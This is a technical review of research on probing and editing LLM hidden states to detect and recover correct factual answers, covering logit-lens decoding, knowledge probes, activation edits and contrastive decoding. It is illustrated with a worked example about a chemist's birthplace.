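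The probe's AUC of 0.76 at the end of the question can't come from checking an answer, because the model hasn't written one yet. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the model's state at that point reflects its general ability to answer the question. For Ferrand, we might learn from the probe that an error is likely, but not that the right answer is "Lyon".

The probes transferred only between tasks requiring similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. On other tasks, they did no better than scores based on the model's output. This is evidence against a single direction for truth that works on every task. In some cases, a probe could pick out the right answer even though the model usually generated a wrong one. *Inside-Out* later tested this observation with many more samples.

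In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) tested how well detectors of correct answers transfer between factual datasets, using the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They trained the detectors on questions that require several facts, then evaluated them on answers to single-fact questions from other datasets. A detector that used only hidden states had an AUC of 0.83 on the original kind of question and 0.92, 0.80 and 0.86 on three new datasets. As in the earlier study, most of the useful information was in the answer's tokens.

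On the original kind of question, classifiers that saw only text came within a few points of the full detector, which combined several internal signals. They did much worse on the hardest new datasets. This suggests that the internal signals contained something more general than surface patterns. But the AUC compares answers to different questions, so part of the signal could still reflect the model's familiarity with the subject. On TriviaQA, comparing ten sampled answers worked better than the full detector, with an AUC of up to 0.92 against 0.87.

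Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models generated their own answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data. They also warn that automatic marking rules can create a signal that probes detect. For example, a rule that accepts any reply containing "Lyon" is more likely to mark long replies correct, so a probe could partly predict the label from length.

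Orgad and colleagues used automatic rules to label most of their datasets, so the warning applies to their results. Liu and colleagues instead kept only answers that a grading model labeled the same way under three versions of its prompt, and humans agreed with 98% of a sample of these labels. The two studies from 2026 differ in how well text alone transfers, probably because they use different labels and features. A new probe therefore needs its own text-only comparison on the data where it will be used.

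### Hidden from the answer but visible in the logits

When a probe finds information that the model's answer doesn't show, that information may already be in the output scores. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although only half the conclusions were valid.

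The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. The probe told valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for features based on shared words. Ranking the problems by their margin, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO", required no training and gave an AUC of 0.89. Nearly all of the signal had therefore reached the final layer. But every margin was positive, so the model ranked "YES" above "NO" on every problem. The margins were on average 4.6 standard deviations too high. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%.

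Comparing the probe with the output margin leads to different diagnoses:

| Probe | Output margin | Diagnosis | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well | Ranks well | The model leans towards one answer | Correct the cut-off or change the prompt |
| Ranks well | Near chance | The readout misses the information | Edit the hidden state |
| Near chance | Near chance | No linear probe finds the information | Nothing that only reads or recalibrates the state |

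As the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output margin shrank from 0.08 to less than 0.01. In a separate task about movements on a grid, the model couldn't track long paths, and both the probe and the margin performed close to chance. On shorter paths, the AUC was 0.70 for the probe and 0.59 for the margin, so the probe detected information that was mostly missing from the output.

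The offset towards "YES" resembles the baseline advantage for "Paris" in the Ferrand example, but the logic problems always compare the same two tokens, so one correction works for all of them, whereas each pair of cities has its own baseline margin. The logic problems also state their premises in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall a fact.

### A knowledge probe and a prediction probe

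We can train two probes on the same state, one to predict the right answer and one to predict the model's answer, instead of comparing one probe with the output. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) does this at the last token of multiple-choice prompts. The *knowledge probe* was trained on the answer key, and the *prediction probe* was trained on the options the model chose. Each probe gives every option a score, and the researchers treat these scores as the state's coordinates in two small subspaces.

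If the model used everything that the knowledge probe reads, the two sets of scores should agree. They nearly agreed on scientific questions but often diverged on questions about common misconceptions.

Park and colleagues then edited the state so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's. Suppose the prediction probe gives options A and B scores of 3 and 1, while the knowledge probe gives them 1 and 2. The method, called KAPPA, looks for the smallest change to the state after which the prediction probe also gives 1 and 2. Leaving out the probes' constant terms, the edited state is

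$$h'=h+W_p(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}(W_k^\top h-W_p^\top h)$$

where $W_k$ and $W_p$ contain the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes, with one column per option. The part in the last brackets is the difference between the two sets of scores, and the rest turns it into the shortest step that removes the difference.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies were as follows. The last column gives the best of three versions, which edited one, three or six layers:

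| Benchmark | Model | Knowledge probe | Model after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| GSM8K (word problems in arithmetic) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics) | 54.7% | 54.9% | Little change |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | 85.2% | Little change |

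The benchmarks closest to the Ferrand question show almost no gap. A probe trained on an answer key can learn a general rule from other questions, but it can't learn a new fact about a particular chemist. Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is "undetermined". Park and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B chose this option 13–27% of the time, while its knowledge probes chose it 38–51% of the time. They suggest that models tend to give a definite answer even when they have encoded that they shouldn't.

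The probe was trained on the answer key, which the model never saw, and may have learned that "undetermined" is often right in this benchmark. The model's states could contain the information needed to apply that rule, such as whether the passage says who was responsible, even if the model had not worked out the right option. A similar rule, such as avoiding the familiar claim, could work on TruthfulQA. A text-only classifier trained on the same key would show how many questions such rules can answer correctly.

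KAPPA raises the model's accuracy by writing the knowledge probe's answer into the directions that predict the model's choice. The gain is good evidence that those directions influence the output, but it doesn't show where the knowledge came from, because writing the answer key there instead would probably raise accuracy even more.

The probes usually failed to transfer to other benchmarks unless the tasks were similar. The researchers also removed the options from the prompt, let Qwen2.5 7B answer freely, and edited one layer. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%, a slightly larger gain than the same edit produced with the options present. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.7%.

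### Reading the model's opinion of its answer

A probe trained to recognise correct answers may instead recognise answers that the model considers correct. These are usually the same answers, so ordinary tests can't show which kind the probe recognises. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where they differ.

Lu had four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer each question eight times. The questions were about mathematics and which actor played a role in a film. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each, saved the hidden state at each answer's last token and then asked the model separately whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only pairs for which the model gave both verdicts with a probability of at least 70%.

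Right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help distinguish a probe for correctness from a probe for what the model endorses. If the right answer is "Lyon" but the model rejects it and endorses "Paris", a probe for correctness should score "Lyon" higher than "Paris", and a probe for endorsement should do the reverse.

Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average state for wrong answers from the average state for right answers in one subject area, then tested it on the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.87. The training labels recorded only whether answers were correct, not whether the model endorsed them.

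Lu then used the combinations of correctness and opinion to estimate one direction for correctness and another for opinion. The opinion direction predicted the model's verdict in all eight tests, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 in every test, so it usually scored the wrong answer higher. Differences in response length and probability didn't explain the pattern. Within a single subject area, the correctness direction scored above chance only for Llama on mathematics.

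Cases where the model is confidently wrong are difficult for a probe by construction. Suppose the state contains one imperfect clue about whether an answer is right, and the model's verdict depends on that clue. When the verdict is confidently wrong, the clue is usually misleading, so a probe that uses it will make the same error. Lu's result is therefore compatible with probes detecting some information about correctness, but it shows that this kind of direction mostly fails when its output would have to differ from the model's verdict. Evidence of hidden knowledge has to come from those cases.

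The probe in *Inside-Out* beat P(True), which is also a measure of the model's opinion. Unless the difference in answer format explains the gain, the probe picked up information that the single P(True) prompt didn't bring out. The average over all pairs of answers doesn't show whether the probe also beats P(True) when the model confidently prefers the wrong answer, but running Lu's comparison on Gekhman and colleagues' data would. Lu also tested simple differences between averages, and a probe trained specifically on the conflict cases might do better.

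### When "true" means "as predicted"

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) that a model can recognise a false statement by comparing the word it reads with the word it would have predicted. This theoretical account suggests how a probe for truth could come to agree with the model's errors, since the comparison depends on the model's own predictions.

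They start from the observation that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if the events were independent. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next sentence better by relying less on its stored facts.

To study how this works, they trained a transformer with one layer on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. After the model reads a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$, its state contains

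$$-\alpha_1 e_x+\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1 u_{g(x)}-\beta_2 u_y$$

where $g(x)$ is the attribute stored for the subject and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject stored for the attribute. The $e$ vectors represent input tokens, the $u$ vectors represent output tokens, and the coefficients are positive. If the model reads the attribute it has stored, the first two terms partly cancel, and so do the last two. With all four coefficients equal to 1, the squared length of this part is 0 for a match and 4 for a mismatch. Normalisation turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can read.

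In a similar model that also learned its embeddings, the facts appeared within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. In both models, the "true" attribute is the one that occurred most often with the subject in training.

For the Ferrand question, the comparison would depend on which city the model retrieves when it processes her name. If it retrieves "Paris", then "Paris" matches and "Lyon" does not, so a probe that detects this signal would label the wrong answer true, as in Lu's conflict cases. The probe could identify "Lyon" only if the model retrieves "Lyon" but a later step changes the answer, or if processing "Lyon" helps the model retrieve Ferrand from the city.

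Ravfogel and colleagues found that, for one kind of fact, a linear classifier could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B. A statement's correct ending was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the model's state towards the average for true statements usually made the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences. This direction therefore affects recall, but these results don't show whether the model computes it by matching predictions with the text. The researchers don't claim that large models use exactly this mechanism.

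### Testing the probe where the model is wrong

The probes in *Inside-Out* and in Lu's study read a hidden state after an answer had appeared, and Park and colleagues put the options in the prompt. Orgad and colleagues also probed the end of the question, but only to predict whether the model's answer would be right, not what the right answer was. These results suggest that hidden states can help recognise right answers better than some output scores do, but they don't show that the right answer was decodable when the model chose its first token. Showing that would require a naming probe that succeeds on questions the model gets wrong.

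Suppose we test such a probe on 400 new people, using cities that each occur often enough in training. The model gives the right birthplace for 280 of them and the probe for 300. The total might suggest that the states contain only slightly more than the model uses, but we need to look at the two groups separately:

| | Model right (280 people) | Model wrong (120 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming probe right | 272 | 28 |
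| Text-only classifier right | 90 | 10 |

A probe that had only learned to predict the model's answer would get none of the 120 errors right. The text-only classifier trains on the same birthplaces as the naming probe, so access to labels doesn't explain the difference between 28 and 10. These results would be fairly strong evidence that some of the states favour the right city in a form the readout doesn't use.

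The probe's success still might not show that the model recalled the birthplace. If Ferrand's state contains her university, the probe could have learned that people often study near where they were born, and so guess "Lyon" even if the model stored no link between her and that city. A text-only classifier can't make that inference because the university isn't in the prompt. Using invented biographies that assign universities and birthplaces independently, like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, would rule out this explanation. For real people, we can train another probe on the university and check whether the naming probe still finds the birthplace for those who studied elsewhere.

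## Editing the hidden state to see what the answer lacked

A probe can find "Lyon" in the hidden state behind a wrong answer, but it can't show what kept "Lyon" from ranking first. To find out, we can change one thing about the final state and score the tokens again. If "Lyon" ranks first once it has as much support as right answers usually have, more support would have been enough to prevent the error. Ruscio and Thompson made this edit on the same failures from which they tried to decode the right answer. The October revision of their March 2026 study corrects a serious error.

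### Decoding the answers a model gets wrong

Ruscio and Thompson asked each of eight models 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The models had one to eight billion parameters: four were Llama 3 models, three were Qwen2.5 models and one was Mistral 7B. They answered 14–28% of the questions correctly. The researchers then repeated the study on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

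A question counted as a failure if the final layer ranked another word or number token above the first token of the dataset's main answer. This rule is a little too strict because it also counts correct answers that begin with a different token, such as aliases, as failures. The paper's counts imply that these make up about 2–5% of the failures.

For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson tried to read the right answer from hidden states between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They counted the answer as *readable* if its best score at any of these layers beat every decoy's best score. The decoys were answers to other questions about the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces.

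They read the hidden state in three ways: with the logit lens, with a linear map fitted to predict the final state from a middle one, and with a probe trained to compare the state with each candidate's input embedding. Such a probe can recognise cities that were never answers in its training data. As a control, they trained a copy of the probe with a random candidate marked as correct.

| Reader | Readable failures, eight models | Readable failures, Qwen3 |
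|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% | 27–33% |
| Linear map to the final state | 33–43% | 34–41% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% | 25–28% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% | 12–14% |

In the eight models, all three readers succeeded on only 10–16% of failures. Of the failures that the logit lens or the probe could read, both could read only 25–35%, so how many failures count as "readable" depends heavily on the reader.

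The trained probe beat its control by 14–21 percentage points, so for roughly one failure in six, the states seem to contain something about the answer that a probe can learn to use. This could be a hint, such as a French-sounding name, rather than the fact itself, because the control's random labels don't rule out such hints.

### Giving the answer its usual support

For each model, Ruscio and Thompson measured the answer support on questions it got right and took the median as a target $T$. They then changed each failed question's normalised final state along the answer token's row until its support equalled the target:

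$$h' = h + (T - h\cdot u_a)\,u_a$$

They also tried setting the competitor's support to its median on successful questions, and making both changes. The table gives the percentage of failures in which the answer token then ranked first:

| Edit | Eight models | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer support set to the median | 83–92% | 47–85% |
| Competitor's support set to the median | 3–8% | 1–6% |
| Both | 86–97% | 67–92% |
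| Step of the same length in a random direction | Under 1% | Under 1% |

For Qwen3, the second edit could only lower the competitor's support. In the eight models, the edit could also raise that support if it started below the median. Weakening the competitor rarely helped in either case, probably because another wrong token usually took its place.

The first edit's high success rate is partly to be expected. Tokens usually rank first because they have a lot of support, so a token with the median support among top-ranked tokens tends to rank first too. The success rate also rises with the target. For Llama-3.2-1B, the edit recovered 32% of failures with the 25th percentile as the target, 83% with the median and 96.5% with the 75th percentile.

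A random direction is also a weak control, since it barely overlaps with any token's row. A stricter control would give the same support to a wrong answer, such as "Lille". If "Lille" then ranked first just as often, the result would show how strongly support affects the ranking, but not whether the model had recalled Lyon. Ruscio and Thompson present the edit as a test of what is sufficient at the final layer. It can't be used to correct the model's answers, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

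### Predicting when the edit fails

The edit can fail because raising the support for "Lyon" also raises the logit for "Paris". The competitor's remaining lead after the edit, $e$ in the earlier formula, is the *excess*. In the worked example, each unit of support for "Lyon" adds 0.45 to the logit for "Paris", so with a target of 12.5 the excess is

$$18.75 + 0.5\times 0.45 - 12.5\times 1.5 = 0.225$$

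"Lyon" now has the support that "Paris" had before the edit, but "Paris" has also risen and still ranks higher. The excess of "Paris" over "Lyon" falls to zero at a target of about 12.71 and to −0.3 at 13.

Ruscio and Thompson checked the formula on every Qwen3 failure. The edit always failed when the excess was positive, as it had to, so the informative cases are those where a third token made the edit fail despite a negative excess. The paper's percentages imply that there were only 16 of these among 666 failed edits. In the other 650, the original competitor stayed ahead.

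The share of failures with a positive excess fell from 51% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 14% in the largest, though not with every increase in size. The paper doesn't establish why. One possibility is that the token rows overlap more in small models, which have fewer dimensions.

### Correcting for common tokens

The competitor might also win because it starts ahead on almost any prompt. With the average state over all 500 questions as the reference, the baseline margin favoured the competitor in 67–82% of failures in the eight models and 75–85% in Qwen3. With ordinary Wikipedia text as the reference, the range for the eight models was 64–75%, so the three example questions in the prompt don't explain the pattern. In the eight models, the baseline margin correlated with token frequency at 0.50 to 0.57, so frequency can account for about a quarter to a third of the margin's variation.

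Removing the frequency direction from the final state recovered the answer in about 1% of Qwen3 failures, compared with 1.5–2.7% for removing a random direction.

The worked example suggests why. If the final state extends 8 units along the frequency direction, removing that part lowers the logit of "Paris" from 18.75 to 14.75 and that of "Lyon" from 18 to 15.6. "Lyon" overtakes "Paris", but a rare token with a logit of 16 and no component along the frequency direction stays at 16 and now ranks above both, because the correction helps every rare token, whether or not it fits the question.

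### Whether readable answers are easier to rescue

Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure, in which the right answer could be read from the middle layers, with an unreadable one that had a similar selection margin. With the logit lens as the reader, the edit worked less often on the readable failures in all thirteen models, even though we might expect them to need only a small push at the end. The difference was 7–16 percentage points in the eight models and 8–31 in Qwen3, although in several models it was within the range of chance.

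Part of this comes from the design of the edit. Suppose the model also gets a second person from Lyon wrong, with a logit of 16.5 for "Lyon" and 17.25 for "Paris". The margin is −0.75, as for Ferrand, but "Lyon" has a support of only 11. Raising the support to a target of 12.5 for both people adds 0.5 for Ferrand and 1.5 for the second person. "Paris" still has the higher logit for Ferrand, but for the second person "Lyon" rises to 18.75 and "Paris" to about 17.9.

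The Qwen3 results fit this explanation. At similar margins, failures where the logit lens could read the answer started with 0.7 to 1.7 more units of answer support than the other failures, so the edit moved them less. They were also more likely to have a positive excess. A readable answer may therefore already have fairly good support but rank below an unusually strong competitor. A fairer comparison would give both people the same increase in support.

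### Borrowing the state from a successful prompt

The target in these edits is a number chosen from other questions. A more natural source of support is the model's own state when it answers the same question correctly. Ruscio and Thompson tried four prompt formats, differing in details such as "Question:" or "Q:", and looked for questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They found only 18 to 45 such questions among the 500 for each of the eight models. They searched further for the Qwen3 models and found 60 for each.

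They then ran the failing prompt and replaced some of its activations at the last position with those from the successful prompt. For comparison, they took the replacements from a successful prompt about another fact. These are the shares of Qwen3 failures in which the answer token then ranked first:

| Replaced | From the same fact | From another fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers | 67–90% | 0–23% |
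| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 57–75% | 0–32% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 32–57% | 15–23% |

The late MLPs had a statistically clear effect in all five models, but the gain from late attention was clear in only two. Replacement also worked in the middle layers, where replacing the attention and MLP outputs in an equally large band recovered 52–77% of the answers. In the eight models, replacing the whole state at the layer where the logit lens read the answer best was not reliably better than replacing it at another layer in the same range.

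Late replacements also come close to copying the finished answer, because the successful prompt's state already makes "Lyon" likely and should do the same in its new place. A prompt about another fact usually has a different answer, so its state couldn't be expected to help. A more informative test would take the state from a prompt about another person born in Lyon. If that worked equally well, the original replacement would have supplied the word "Lyon" rather than anything about Ferrand.

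Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the evidence that the logit lens reads affects the output. In 60 readable failures per model, they removed the part of the middle state along the answer token's direction. This lowered the final margin by 1.4–3.5 logits across the eight models, while removing an equally long part along a random direction changed almost nothing. The early evidence therefore contributes to the final score, but the test doesn't show that later layers use it to compute the answer. The hidden state is a running sum, so anything subtracted in a middle layer stays missing at the end unless later layers replace it.

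### From the first token to the whole answer

Getting the first token right often isn't enough to get the whole answer right. With the median edit at the first step and ordinary generation afterwards, only 31–38% of failures in the eight models became fully correct answers. In Qwen3, the figure was 21–37%, compared with 1.5–5% from only restricting the first token to words and numbers. Sometimes another candidate starts with the same token, and the model may have completed that name instead. But some answers went wrong even when no other candidate starts with that token.

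Because the edit comes after the last layer, it affects the rest of the reply only through the token the model emits. We could get the same continuation without editing the hidden state by starting the reply with the right token.

Sok and colleagues did this with 16 instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English trivia questions. Among answers of at least two tokens, the right first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40–50% in 13 of the models, including the largest ones, and lower in the three weakest. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered it in Llama-3.1.

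The first token also gives away information. Someone who knows only that the answer is a French city starting with "Ly" will guess Lyon. To separate such guesses from knowledge, Sok and colleagues compared the right start with equally probable wrong starts for the same type of answer. The models continued the right start more confidently, even when it was not among their top candidates. Supplying the right first token corrected about two-thirds of errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below 1,000th.

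### How one extra step changed a conclusion

The earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study reported that raising answer support almost never changed the first token in Qwen2.5-3B. It classified models as limited either by weak answers or by strong competitors. The revised version reports a recovery rate of 90.7% for the same model. It withdraws the classification and instead calculates the excess separately for each question.

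The cause was the double normalisation described earlier. Applying the learned rescaling twice can reverse a ranking. Take a state with two entries, both equal to 1, and learned factors of 2 and 0.5:

| | State | Lyon, with row (1, 4) | Paris, with row (1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled once | (2, 0.5) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Rescaled twice | (4, 0.25) | 5 | 6.25 |

The second normalisation would also divide the state by its root mean square, but this changes both scores by the same factor.

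Comparing the computed top token with the model's own catches the error. Of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest agreement, at 16%. Correlation is a much weaker check. The distorted logits had an average correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with the model's own in all eight, even though the top tokens were often wrong. In Qwen3, the corrected method reproduced the model's top token in 98–100% of cases, and every remaining disagreement was an exact tie.

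Ruscio and Thompson changed the prompts and the selection of questions at the same time, so they don't attribute the whole difference in Qwen2.5-3B to normalisation. They also fixed an answer matcher that had accepted empty replies. Some comparisons for the original eight models remain provisional, because the software matched records by question text and could mix up repeated questions. The Qwen3 runs don't have this problem.

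### Correcting an answer without knowing it

A usable correction has to favour "Lyon" without anyone telling it that Lyon is right. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, tries to do so by comparing layers. It applies the logit lens to an earlier layer and scores each token by how much its probability has grown since:

$$F(t)=\log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(t)}{q_{\text{early}}(t)}$$

DoLa considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, often a tenth. It compares the final layer with the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from it. The method is based on the assumption that facts emerge late, so a right answer should gain more in the later layers than a wrong one.

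In the decoy example, "Lyon" led "Paris" by 1 logit at layer 20 and trailed by 0.75 at the end. DoLa subtracts the earlier lead from the final one and gives "Lyon" a score of $-0.75-1=-1.75$ relative to "Paris", which makes the error worse. Had "Paris" led by 2 at layer 20, the score would have been $-0.75+2=1.25$, and "Lyon" would have ranked above "Paris". DoLa can therefore correct errors in which the wrong answer led early, but not those in which the right answer led early and then fell behind.

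Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. One of their measures was accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when each question has one right option:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% |
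| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% |

These results use the best settings for each model, which favours DoLa. Even so, only Llama 1 and Pythia improved, and Pythia got worse on a second test that uses news text. The original study reported results only for Llama 1. It also added up the scores $F$ as though they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. With correct scoring, DoLa raised one measure of truthfulness for Llama 1 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, rather than to 0.64.

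Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa's assumption is wrong for most models. In the four models they plot, right and wrong answers both have low probabilities until the same layer, where both rise, so earlier layers can't do much to distinguish them. The choice of layer may also be less flexible than intended. *PruneCD* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa almost always picked the lowest layer it was allowed to use. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention patterns to choose the layer instead.

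A method like this must also preserve answers that were already right. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. One setting, using a middle layer of Mistral 7B, corrected 22 errors but spoiled 16 right answers. On the questions the model had originally got wrong, it also pushed the correct answer down from a typical rank of 16 to 20. No setting gave a meaningful net gain while preserving at least 97% of the right answers.

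*Inference-time intervention*, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes hidden states rather than final scores. It uses probes to find attention heads whose outputs differ between true and false answers, then shifts those outputs towards the "true" side during generation.

A fixed shift can't supply Ferrand's birthplace. If we added the same vector $v$ to every final state, the margin of "Lyon" over "Paris" would change by $v\cdot(w_a-w_b)$ for everyone, so a vector that improved answers about people born in Lyon would worsen answers about people born in Paris. The intervention acts in earlier layers, where the same shift can have different effects for different people. It might, for instance, make later layers rely more on whatever the model has recalled, but the right answer still has to come from the model.

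Recent tests of the method have had mixed results. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), it lowered Gemma-2-2B's combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 48.6 to 47.5, but raised a second model's score from 46.2 to 53.2. In the second model, truthful answers rose from 47% to 59% while informative answers fell from 97% to 90%, so some of the gain may come from giving less information.

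*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports modest gains in Llama-2-7B-Chat and notes that the method's probes are trained on TruthfulQA, which gives the method an advantage on that benchmark. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, which is a different problem from finding one chemist's birthplace.

Applying the same shift to every reply can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as *Steering When Necessary* (2025) notes. Its method instead adjusts the strength of the shift and leaves replies alone when they seem correct. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested several steering methods with one fixed setting each, as a deployed system would have to use them, and found that earlier evaluations often overestimated the methods' reliability.

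Other new methods use internal signals to choose among continuations. In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) penalise text for which the middle layers are unstable, and report better factual accuracy in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a small probe to score candidates during generation. Both methods can help only if the right answer is among the candidates and the signal favours it.

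Sok and colleagues ran into the second of these limits when they searched over possible first characters without using the right answer. The search helped little because the models usually ranked their own wrong start highest. With sampled reasoning, which needs neither the answer nor access to the hidden state, the same models could also correct most of the errors that the right first token corrected.
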